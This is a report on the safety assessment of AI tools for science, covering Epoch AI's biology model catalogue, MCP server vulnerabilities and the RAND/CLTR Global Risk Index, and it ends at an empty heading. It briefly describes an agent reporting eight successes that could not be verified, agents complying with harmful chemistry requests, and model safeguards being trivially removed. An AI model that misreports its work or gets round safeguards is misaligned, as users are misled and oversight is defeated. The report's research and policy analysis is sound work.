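# Checking the safety of a growing number of AI tools for science

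## What has to be checked, and why the work grows

An AI tool for science is any AI model, agent or agent-callable program that researchers use in their work. Biologists use such tools to predict protein shapes, chemists use them to plan syntheses, and people in almost every field use them to search papers and write code. A safety check is an attempt to find out whether and how a tool could cause harm. The companies behind the largest language models now run such checks before each release, but checks are rare elsewhere. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a catalogue from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists 1,196 models, of which only 3.2% have any documented safeguard.

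### The tools

A specialised model does one scientific job. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. It is a biological AI tool, meaning an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. Models like this mostly take sequences and structures as input. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that they cannot recognise what a user intends or refuse a request. A researcher might also ask a language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, why an experiment failed. This kind of model can refuse requests.

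An agent is a language model that plans steps and calls other tools to carry them out. CRISPR-GPT, for example, helps plan gene-editing experiments and writes the protocols, and junior researchers have made successful edits with it. The programs that agents call are easier to overlook. One may only look up a protein in a public database and return the entry. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, and these are called MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the public MCP registry, points out that even a server with a small job runs code with the user's credentials and access to the user's files.

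### Three kinds of harm

Deliberate misuse gets more attention than any other harm in biology and chemistry. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a model built for drug discovery to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

Users who mean no harm can still have accidents or get wrong results. An assistant may overlook a hazard in a lab procedure. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested 19 models on laboratory scenarios, and none of those tested on identifying hazards scored above 70%, though these models are now old. An agent may also report work that it has not done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the successes could be verified. Eight tasks is a tiny sample, but this kind of failure is serious because the user sees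 nothing wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a library of scientific tools for agents, uses the term "silent failures" for errors that neither the agent nor the user is told about.

Software security flaws let an outsider attack the person who runs the tool, and they tend to be ordinary. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines six cases, none of which needed a new attack technique, although some of the flaws were in official and widely used software. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers and estimates that about 7.6% have a serious weakness, most often a network connection that anyone can use without logging in.

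*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) defines the categories a little differently. It separates reliability (accurate, reproducible results) from safety (no unintended physical or biological harm), and uses "security" to mean protection against malicious misuse. Programmers who call a tool secure usually mean that its code has no vulnerabilities.

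Passing a check for one kind of harm does not show that a tool is safe from others. A scan for open network connections does not show whether a protein-design program can produce something dangerous, or whether its designs work. Accuracy tests do not show how easily a tool can be misused, either. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared five science agents with the bare language models inside them. Some of the agents complied with harmful chemistry requests more often than the bare model did, but they had not uniformly become worse at answering science questions, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the change.

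### What a safety claim about one tool has to contain

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Per-tool assurance is narrower and consists of evidence for a safety claim about a specific version of a specific tool, for a stated use. The idea comes from the safety case, which engineers have long used for dangerous machinery. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Few academic tools will get a full safety case, but a more modest safety claim needs the same parts.

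Checkers have to identify the tool, and its name alone is not enough. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept their name in the registry while their address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user's software cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The version matters because tools change without notice. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while every identifier stayed the same. The share that changed is probably higher, since the registry has no record of what each server's tools do.

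How much evidence a tool needs depends on its stated use. A predicted protein structure needs less evidence if it helps a student choose which experiment to try first than if it replaces the experiment. The evidence is nearly always indirect. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that safety tests measure proxies. For biological risk, testers might check whether a model answers virology questions correctly, because nobody would carry out an attack as a test. A claim based on such a test should not go beyond what the proxy supports.

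Finally, the claim needs an expiry. A calendar date is often a poor choice because tools can change quickly. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Lee and colleagues instead tie expiry to events, and would repeat the tests whenever the underlying model, its instructions, its available tools or the logic that orders its steps changes. Their results support this, because the model's safety behaviour did not reliably carry over when it was installed in an agent. Some combinations did worse than the bare model and others did the same or better, and the bare model's results did not show which combinations would do worse.

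Three activities supply or accompany the evidence, and people often run them together. Epoch AI keeps them apart in its catalogue:

- A risk assessment is a judgement of a tool's possible harms from documents and expert opinion, without running the tool.
- An evaluation is a test in which someone runs the tool and measures its behaviour or capability.
- A safeguard is a measure that limits harm, such as filtered training data, output filters or restricted access.

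An evaluation gives firmer evidence than a risk assessment but answers a narrower question. In biology it can also be hazardous, because testing whether a tool can design a dangerous virus might require designing one. For that reason Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that governments should begin with risk assessments based on published papers and use them to decide what to test further. Safeguards also need testing, and someone has to try to get round them before they count as evidence of safety. Epoch AI recorded whether developers reported safeguards but did not judge whether the safeguards worked.

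### How much work this makes

Because a claim covers one tool, one version and one use, the work multiplies:

*hours per year = tools × releases per year × uses × hours per check*

Suppose there are 1,000 tools, each with 2 releases a year and 3 distinct uses, and that checking one release for one use takes 40 hours. Checking every release for every use would then take 240,000 hours a year, or about 133 people working full-time at 1,800 hours a year each. If the number of tools and the number of releases per tool both doubled, the hours would quadruple.

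None of these inputs is extreme. After about a year, the MCP registry held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers, or an average of 3.4 per server. Most servers had published only one version, while a few had published many in a day. Most also have nothing to do with science. Still, spending one hour on each record would take 40 person-years. Forty hours per check is a guess, and the true figure depends on the method. Reading the published paper could take a day, while laboratory work could take months.

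Even 133 people could be hard to find. The UK government estimates that 12,500 people already work in AI assurance in Britain alone, but they serve the whole economy, and assurance firms there report trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills. People who can judge both a genome model and its code are presumably rarer still. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, it takes six months to a year on average, so a tool with two releases a year would have a new version by about the time the old one was certified.

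The formula also counts each tool alone, and so leaves out the combinations that an agent can make of them.

### Four ways to cut it

Nobody proposes doing all of this checking. Each way of reducing the work shrinks one factor, and the table shows each applied in turn to the same hypothetical example.

| Change to the example | Factor that shrinks | Hours per year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
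| No change | none | 240,000 | 133 |
| Check only 200 of the 1,000 tools | Tools | 48,000 | 27 |
| Check the 1,000 tools as 400 families | Tools, counted by family | 96,000 | 53 |
| Let one result cover both releases in a year | Releases | 120,000 | 67 |
| Automate all but 4 of the 40 hours | Hours per check | 24,000 | 13 |

Reviewers who check fewer tools learn nothing about the ones they skip, so they depend on triage, the quick sorting that decides which tools get a closer look. Good signals for this sorting are hard to find. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's popularity, measured in stars (the bookmarks that users leave on its code page), and the number of problems in it. Serious findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers, though, affecting 7.5% of them, compared with 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth. A reviewer who checked only the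 popular servers would therefore cover the most users but miss the worst code. Computing power, which regulators have used to pick out risky language models, may also be a poor signal. Halstead expects it to track risk less closely in biological tools, because they differ so much from one another.

Epoch AI finds that about one model in five is a derivative, made by training an existing base model further for a narrower task. For some flaws, a check on the base model also covers its derivatives. Similarly, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* argues that repairing the shared toolkit developers use to build their MCP servers protects many projects with little effort. But a check on the base model misses anything added by further training, which can include exactly the ability that the base model's developers left out.

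Reusing an old result for a new release or a similar use means giving up the assurance that nothing important has changed. In the census, servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious finding. This is a correlation, and Kraishan thinks careless development causes both. Even so, reuse is least trustworthy for the tools whose changes are hardest to notice.

Automation reduces the work more than anything else in the table, but it makes errors. Kraishan's scanner covered more than 14,000 servers, too many for any team to read by hand. A manual review of 294 of its findings showed that 44% were false alarms. The rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. The scanner was wrong in 3 of 42 cases when it flagged software that loads outside code without fixing its version, but in 35 of 42 when it flagged command injection, where outside text can reach the computer as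 an instruction. Somebody has to sort out the false alarms, which takes up some of the hours saved. Misses looked rare, with real problems in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had passed, though a single person did all the labelling. The scanner also works by searching for known patterns in code, which misuse and wrong results mostly don't leave.

### Why academic tools are harder to cover

A company with twenty models can have one safety team check them all, but universities produce the vast majority of published models in biology, and no such team is responsible for those. Halstead notes that leading biological tools are fairly cheap to build and that their developers are spread over many institutions and countries, so a voluntary norm works only if a large, varied group follows it. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) describes a statement in which an international group of model developers committed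 to evaluating dangerous capabilities before release. Such a pledge applies only to those who sign it, and it does not give a small laboratory the time or expertise to do the evaluations.

Open release is the next difficulty. Companies can restrict who uses a tool. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein-design model AlphaProteo only to selected researchers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Academic custom, however, is to release tools openly. Halstead writes that the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools are open for anyone to download and alter. Epoch AI's count is lower, with code to run the model available for about 58% of models and open weights (the published parameters that let anyone run or alter a model) for about 23%.

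Openness does help the checker in one way, by making the code available to inspect. Kraishan could scan the two thirds of the registry whose code was public, but had to leave out the rest. Outside reviewers of company products often cannot get the information they need, according to the UK government's roadmap.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can correct it, watch how people use it, or switch it off. Developers who release the weights openly lose this control over the copies other people download. Open weights spread quickly and irreversibly, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts it, and no one can monitor them centrally. Chan and colleagues go further and call every safeguard they discuss unenforceable once the weights are out. If a check then finds a serious problem, the developers can publish a warning and a better version, but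 the old copies keep working. A check on these tools therefore does the most good before release, when usually only the small group that built the tool can run it.

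## Epoch AI's catalogue of biology models

Outsiders cannot check a tool they have never heard of, so checking has to start with a list. Making one is difficult because academic groups usually announce a new model in a paper and do not register it anywhere. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call the information about this field scattered and unstructured, and worry that policymakers lack an accurate picture of it. A list also gives the total needed to work out what share of models have safeguards. Twenty models with safeguards would be 80% of a field of 25, but only 2% of a field of 1,000.

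Epoch AI compiled its first list of biology models mainly by reviewing the literature. When Villalobos and Atanasov described it in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), it had just over 360 models, chosen with a preference for recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* warns that some important models are probably missing. Ruiz Serra and colleagues collected 130 models from five literature reviews and found only 33 of them in Epoch AI's list, which had grown to 383 models by January 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since Epoch AI never aimed for a complete list, but a small team reading papers one by one clearly misses many models. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a much larger catalogue, compiled mostly by language models and commissioned by the grantmaker Sentinel Bio.

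### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

The new catalogue covers biology models released since September 2024. Epoch AI sorted them into nine categories adapted from the Global Risk Index, which ranks biological AI tools by risk. The catalogue also includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly papers, and ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review. A typical query matched papers containing both a term from one category, such as "protein folding", and a term for AI, such as "deep learning". The search produced about 34,000 candidate papers. Staff manually added the notable models they already knew about, so the search mattered mostly for finding obscure ones.

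GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on its title and abstract. Papers marked "maybe" went on to the next round, because Epoch AI thought it worse to lose a relevant paper than to screen an irrelevant one. In that round, a language model applied a similar test to the full text. Software fetched most of the papers from open servers but failed to fetch 643. Staff downloaded 478 of these by hand and dropped the other 165, which they would have had to buy.

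Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash read each remaining paper and filled in a form with the biology model's name, category, size, training data, accessibility and base model, if it had one. It had to back up its answers with word-for-word quotations. A separate pass covered only safety work. Developers got credit for describing safety measures they had taken, such as removing the sequences of dangerous pathogens from the training data, but not for acknowledging a risk or arguing that the benefits outweighed it.

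Finally, staff picked out 72 models as notable. A model could qualify by having a well-known developer, a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations, or more than 1,000 stars on its code page, and staff could also add models at their discretion. A researcher went through each notable model's paper and confirmed or corrected every field. Only AI annotated the other 1,124 entries, except those that recorded a safeguard, which staff also checked.

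Automation saved a lot of work. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) found that people took an average of 36 minutes per health research paper to fill in similar forms. At that speed, one person would need 600 hours, or a third of a working year, to get through a thousand papers, not counting the time to screen the 34,000 candidates.

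### How rare safety work is

Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of the 1,196 models, a risk-related evaluation for 2.3%, and at least one of the two for only 3%. Frontier language models make up 60% of the models with a risk assessment and 68% of those with an evaluation. About twelve other models have a risk assessment and about nine have an evaluation. These include the Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2 and Google's research agent AI Co-Scientist.

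Safeguards follow the same pattern. Epoch AI found them in 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the other models. The 1.4% must cover the whole catalogue, although it appears in a sentence that begins with notable models. Only about 50 notable models are not frontier language models, and 1.4% of 50 is less than one model. Epoch AI reports only percentages, but the approximate counts below fit all of them.

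| Group | Models | With a safeguard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 1,196 | 38 | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| All other models | 1,174 | 17 | 1.4% |
| Other models on the notable list | 50 | 4 | 8% |

Epoch AI sometimes calls the 1.4% group "non-LLM" models, but the label is loose because the group includes agents that contain a language model. Some of those agents may refuse harmful requests because the underlying model does, although Lee and colleagues found that models do not reliably keep refusing once they are installed in an agent.

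The kinds of safeguard differ too. Nearly all the frontier models that have safeguards use filters that work while the model is running, and 62% restrict access. Only one of the 17 other models appears to use such a filter. About eleven use safety techniques applied after the main training, which can include teaching a model to refuse. About six, including Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3, were trained on data that excludes dangerous sequences.

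The earlier, smaller list gave a similar result, with safeguards for fewer than 3% of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a survey in which 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. The earlier list included only models trained directly on biological data and favoured prominent ones, while more than half of the safeguards in the new catalogue belong to frontier language models. The similarity between the earlier figure and the new catalogue's 3.2% therefore does not show that nothing has changed.

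### Who builds the models and how they share them

Universities developed the most models, followed by research institutes and then companies. Companies account for a much larger share of the notable models. The majority of the catalogue comes from the United States and China, and about 29% of the models with known developers come from international collaborations. Epoch AI treats these findings as indicative only, because it could identify the organisation behind just 865 of the models, or about 72%. Protein engineering and the design of small molecules, mostly for drugs, make up nearly half of the entries.

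Most developers (58%) publish code to run their model, 46% share their training data, and 28% share their training code. Only 3.8% of models are available solely through an online interface that the developer controls. The 23% figure for open weights may be too low, because Gemini read the papers but not the code pages they link to, and it could record open weights only if a sentence in the paper confirmed them. If a paper mentioned only that the code was online, the catalogue would miss any weights stored with it. This could explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's count and Halstead's view that the vast majority of leading tools are open.

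Epoch AI counts 253 derivatives, or 21% of the catalogue. Of these, 58 are based on ESM-2, a protein language model trained on millions of sequences, 15 on ProtBERT, and seven each on AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2. Even if a check on a base model fully covered its derivatives, which it doesn't, counting every derivative under its base would only shorten the list from 1,196 entries to 943. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than the 60% in the hypothetical example of 1,000 tools in 400 families. ESM-2 also came out in 2022, before the period the catalogue covers, so a reviewer who checked only the new entries would miss the most common base model.

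The catalogue also links agents to the models they call. If someone found a flaw in one of those models, the links would help show which agents it affects.

### How many entries are wrong

Epoch AI's appendix describes the method in unusual detail, including the search terms and the full instructions to the language models, but it gives no error rate. Staff revised the instructions over several runs, but Epoch AI does not report comparing the results with a set of papers that people had coded independently. The best available evidence about the error rate comes from researchers who tested similar models on similar tasks.

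The evidence on abstract screening is fairly good. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-5 mini 790 references from a medical review, 93 of them relevant. With 100 abstracts in each prompt, it found 99% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 96% of the others. With 400 per prompt, it found only 48% of the relevant ones. Epoch AI seems to have submitted one paper at a time, so that drop probably does not apply. Still, the test covered a single review of randomised trials of one treatment, and recognising a randomised trial is easier than deciding whether a paper introduces a new biology model. Also, if GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted 4% of the irrelevant papers among the 34,000, the full-text round would have to catch about 1,300 of them.

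Extraction is less reliable, and its reliability depends heavily on the field. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, had four leading models extract 22 fields from each of 91 papers. The best one, a larger relative of the model that Epoch AI used, exactly matched the expert answer 56.4% of the time. Exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. In *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (2026), which covers 43 psychology papers, accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 91.3%.

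Whether a paper describes a safeguard may be hard to extract, even though it is a yes-or-no question. In the neuroimaging test, the models did well on fields with a few fixed answers and one usual place in the paper. They scored between 79% and 89% on whether a paper reported calibration metrics, but between 3% and 32% on whether it clearly described how the data had been split, which is also a yes-or-no question. Safeguards have no usual place in a paper, and developers might mention one in the methods, in an ethics statement or in a supplement that the software never downloaded.

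Staff manually checked every entry where Gemini recorded a safeguard, so they could remove any that didn't exist. They checked entries marked "none described" only if the model was notable, so a safeguard that Gemini overlooked in any other model would go uncorrected. This is an understandable way to save time, since a "yes" comes with a quotation that takes a minute to verify, while verifying a "no" requires reading the whole paper. But language models tend to overlook things in this work. The most common error Sercombe and colleagues saw was "not specified" when the information was in the paper. They used an older model, so the rate has probably fallen since.

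The instructions may have added to the problem. They listed four kinds of action for Gemini to look for: filtered training data, evaluations before release, formal risk assessments, and technical measures against hazardous output. They omitted restricted access, although Epoch AI counts it as a safeguard in its results. A laboratory that protected its model only by vetting users could therefore have received a "no".

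The main finding, that safeguards described in developers' papers are rare, holds at any plausible error rate. Of the 17 biology models with safeguards, about 13 are outside the notable list, where a language model, Gemini, did the first reading alone. If Gemini overlooked half of the safeguards there, the true number there would be 26, and the share for all models other than frontier language models would rise from 1.4% to about 2.6%. For the share to reach 10%, Gemini would need to have missed nearly nine out of ten.

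It matters a lot for a single model, because about 1,110 entries have a "no" that no person has confirmed. Excluding frontier language models, about 8% of the notable models have a safeguard, compared with about 1.2% of the rest. Prominent developers may be more careful, or the researchers who read the notable papers may have found safeguards that Gemini would have missed. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations.

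Staff could make a modest extra check by reading 300 of the unconfirmed entries, chosen at random. If they found no overlooked safeguard, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were wrong. Sercombe and colleagues found that a person needs about 13 minutes to review a form that a language model has filled in, so the check would take about 65 hours.

The catalogue has other gaps that the pipeline cannot fill. Some developers consult biosecurity experts without recording it, and others describe their precautions on a website rather than in the paper. The 165 papers behind paywalls are missing, though some would have failed the full-text screening. Epoch AI also knows little about the models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use, which may be among the more capable but are harder for outsiders to obtain. Repeating Ruiz Serra and colleagues' comparison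 with the new catalogue would show how many published models it still misses.

### What an entry is good for

Epoch AI warns that a recorded safeguard shows only that the developers did something. It gives the example of a model whose developers left certain data out of training and then published the weights. Anyone with suitable data can train the model further and recover the missing ability. BioRiskEval, a test suite for open biology models, measures how robust this kind of filtering is. Refusals have a similar weakness. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes testing several open-weight models and finding it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards. Guerra adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either. Epoch AI's count does not distinguish a filter that a user can undo from one that has withstood months of attack.

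The lack of a safeguard is just as hard to interpret. Many of the models predict how well a drug candidate will bind to its target, or what a protein does, and some may not need safeguards. The absence of safeguards on 98.6% of biology models therefore does not show that their developers were negligent. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be more informative, but it cannot be calculated from the catalogue, which does not rate how dangerous each model is. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, points out that a catalogue can record that a model exists, how large it is, whether its weights are public and what safeguards its developers report, but not necessarily what the model enables people to do. Size is a poor substitute for that information, since larger biology models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

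An entry in Epoch AI's catalogue does not identify a tool precisely enough to support a safety claim. The catalogue lists each official variant of a model separately, such as its small and large editions, and includes models that their developers never named. It has no field for the version, and it usually gives the paper's publication date as the release date. A reviewer could use the catalogue to find a model and its developers, but would still have to establish which version people are running and what they use it for.

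Anyone can download the catalogue, but Epoch AI removes the information on safeguards from the public file and shares it on request with researchers and others who have a legitimate interest. Villalobos and Atanasov, who followed the same policy for the earlier list, explain that they want to protect sensitive information while still allowing responsible research. The worry is presumably that a table showing which capable, downloadable models lack safeguards would save a malicious user some searching. The protection is limited, because a determined person could rebuild much of the table from Epoch AI's published instructions and the underlying papers, most of which are public. The policy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because a model's developers are the people most likely to notice that Epoch AI has overlooked their safeguard, and they can't see their own entry without asking for it.

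## The Global Risk Index: ranking tools for closer review

Unlike Epoch AI's catalogue, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rates how dangerous some tools are. Webster, Moulange and colleagues published it in September 2025 for RAND Europe, the European arm of the research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. They found 1,131 tools, graded 57 of them by their potential for misuse, and put 13 in the group that most needs attention. The index is meant to show governments and researchers which tools to look at first. It covers only deliberate misuse, not wrong results or insecure code.

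### From 1,131 tools to 57

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation by one of the index's authors, divides the method into six steps. The team began by defining eight categories of tool, according to the job each does:

- protein engineering
- design of small biomolecules
- design of viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy
- genetic modification and genome design
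- prediction of pathogens' properties
- prediction of how pathogens and their hosts interact
- immune-system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The team then found 890 tools in the scientific literature. Experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. This is close to Epoch AI's 1,196, although Epoch AI counted only models released since September 2024. Chan and colleagues give the index's total as 1,107, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here. About a fifth of the tools came from outside the literature search, which suggests that a team relying on papers alone would miss many.

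In the third step, the team picked out 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then cut these to a "minimal set" of 57. They chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks within each category, different types of software, and different abilities that someone could misuse. The set is therefore neither a random sample nor a list of the 57 most dangerous tools. If ten strong tools did much the same job, one or two could represent the group, and the rest would go without a grade even if they were just as dangerous.

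In the fourth step, the team described the field as a whole. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the finalists from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The team also mapped tools to the "risk chain", the series of steps from a harmful idea to a biological attack, to see where each might help an attacker.

### Two scores and three groups

The team then gave each finalist two scores. The first, misuse-relevant capability, measures how much the tool could help someone who wanted to cause harm. The second, maturity and availability, broadly measures how well developed the tool is and how easily an outsider can obtain it. Finally, the team combined the two into a composite score, which places the tool in one of three groups.

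Zakaria does not give a formula for the combination. The grid below shows the principle, but its levels and cut-offs are invented.

| Misuse-relevant capability | Low maturity and availability | Medium maturity and availability | High maturity and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No immediate action | No immediate action | No immediate action |
| Medium | No immediate action | Amber | Amber |
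| High | Amber | Red | Red |

A hypothetical program called ColdWash suggests changes to laundry enzymes so that detergent works in cold water. It is reliable and free to download, so it scores high on maturity and availability. It can only alter a few harmless enzymes, so it scores low on capability, and the grid puts it in the "no immediate action" group. If the developers retrained ColdWash to redesign almost any protein, its capability score would rise to medium and its grade to amber. If they then withdrew the download and offered the program only to a few vetted users, its availability would fall to low and it would return to "no immediate action", even though its capabilities had not changed. The grade applies to the tool as its developers currently release it, so it could become wrong on the day they publish the weights.

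RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, reports that 13 of the 57 tools were red and 15 were amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29, or 51%, needed no immediate action. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend research competition, reports that protein engineering had more items requiring immediate action than any other category.

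The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the most quoted finding, that 8 of the 13 red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. This is partly a product of the scoring. Availability raises a tool's composite score, so the red group would lean towards open tools even if developers took more care with dangerous ones. Chan and colleagues also report a more informative result, that capability and accessibility were not correlated. Developers did not seem to restrict the more capable tools any more than the less capable ones, though with only 57 tools, the team could have missed a weak relationship.

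The grade closest to a pass, "no immediate action required", means that the assessors did not think the tool needed prompt attention, given what they knew at the time. They did not certify it as safe. A red grade has no legal force, since RAND Europe and CLTR are research organisations and cannot compel developers to act.

The index does not name its finalists, so the public cannot look up a tool's grade. Manlangit and colleagues take this to be a deliberate precaution, like Epoch AI's decision to withhold its data on safeguards. To find out which American and British rules apply to such tools, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. Their list left out ESM-2 and ESM3, which Epoch AI had classified as general-purpose models, and ProteinMPNN, an influential protein-design program that was missing from the data.

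As a result, the index provides no public evidence about any named tool, and the developers of a tool in the lowest-risk group cannot cite its grade.

### Why the Centre preferred documents to tests

The Global Risk Index graded the tools without running them. CLTR had argued for this approach a year earlier, in 2024. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) advised the government to assess biological tools regularly, using the scientific literature and expert opinion, and said that evaluations were not yet practical. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* (Smith and colleagues) explained the reasons.

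Biological tools are too varied for a common test. Testers can put the same questions to many chatbots because they all take in and produce text. But a test of whether a protein-design program can produce toxins wouldn't work on a program that assembles genomes. Each kind of tool would need its own test and people with the skills to run it.

To test only the riskiest tools, a government would first have to know which those are. As Halstead also noted, the developers are scattered and computing power may be a poor guide to risk. AlphaFold 2, for example, took about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, which Smith and colleagues consider fairly limited. They add that nobody knows which step in making a biological weapon holds attackers back the most, and so which kind of tool would help them most. A poorly funded group would also probably benefit from different tools than a well-funded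 one.

Testing a tool also costs more than reading about it and can be hazardous, as Halstead warned. Smith and colleagues add that just writing a test can spread information about how to do a dangerous task. They see little reason to accept the extra cost and risk if papers and experts already provide enough information for a decision.

A risk assessment takes fewer resources than testing, so assessors can cover many tools without guessing beforehand which are dangerous. Smith and colleagues would then use the results to decide what to test. If an assessment points to a risky type of tool and the literature doesn't settle the matter, specialists would red-team examples of it, meaning they would try to get harmful results from them. If they succeeded, they could turn their findings into an automated test for later models. Smith and colleagues are mainly arguing that assessment should come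 before testing. The index follows the same order, and Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming for the priority tools.

The variety of tools has become a weaker argument for an index since 2024. With BioRiskEval, testers of at least some open biology models no longer have to start from scratch with every tool. Choosing what to test is still difficult, and that is the better argument for an index.

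Assessors who don't run the tools rely on papers, which describe what their authors tested, usually on data they chose. A tool may perform differently elsewhere. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaFold. Drug researchers use docking software to predict how a molecule will fit a protein, and several studies found that this software worked less well with AlphaFold's predicted structures than with structures measured in the laboratory. An assessor who relied on AlphaFold's reported accuracy could overrate what it lets people do.

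Assessors can also underrate a tool, which is more worrying. Authors who never looked for a harmful ability will not report one, so the assessor has to guess from what similar tools can do.

There appears to be no published comparison of the index's grades with test results, so nobody outside the project can say how often the grades are wrong. A useful comparison would have to include tools from all three groups, because testing only the red tools would uncover false alarms but not risky tools that the index had placed in the other groups.

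### Whether the evidence is good enough to rank tools

Some researchers doubt that anyone knows enough about the danger to grade it. Peppin and colleagues, who work at universities, research institutes and AI companies, reviewed the public research on AI and biological risk. They found it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in its methods, and knew of no case in which misuse of a biological AI tool had caused real-world harm. They argue that an attacker who had designed something on a computer would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and that the tools themselves are often unreliable. Good biological data is also scarce and expensive, which may slow the tools' improvement.

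Peppin and colleagues therefore ask for "whole-chain" analysis, in which researchers estimate how much a tool changes the chance that an entire attack succeeds, compared with what the attacker could do without it. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds one time in 10,000. A tool that makes one step certain raises this to one in 1,000, a tenfold increase. But if that step already had a 90% chance of success, the same tool would raise the overall chance by only about 11%. A capability score based on the tool alone could be the same in both cases.

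*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that other researchers think the tools are highly likely to give attackers serious help. Zakaria cites two results that are newer than Peppin and colleagues' review. Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could get past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders, which prompted better detection methods. Another group designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These results make it harder to dismiss the tools as unreliable, but they don't measure the chance of a successful attack.

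Agents may also weaken the argument that attackers lack the necessary skills. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, considers how agents could reduce the expertise people need to use biological tools. Even if the software became easier to use, attackers would still need a laboratory and the practical experience to work in one.

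Defenders of the index can reply that it only helps to choose which tools to assess in more depth, which is how Zakaria describes its purpose. If a tool rated red turns out to be harmless, some experts have lost a few days. A ranking also requires less knowledge than a forecast, because assessors need to judge only which tools are more worrying than others. Peppin and colleagues themselves want researchers to pay more attention to specialised biological tools, and say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk.

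This is a good defence of using the index for triage, but it only partly answers the objection. A ranking still depends on a judgement about which abilities matter most to an attacker, and Smith and colleagues admitted that nobody knows which steps are the bottlenecks. If the assessors emphasise the wrong abilities, the ranking will be wrong too. The reply also does not address dangerous tools mistakenly placed in the lowest-risk group, which get no further review.

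The defence also fails if people use the grades for something other than choosing tools for closer review. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels and would allow fully open release only at the lowest. Under such a rule, a false alarm could keep honest scientists from a useful tool, and a quick judgement based on documents would no longer be enough.

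### The planned Risk Index Observatory

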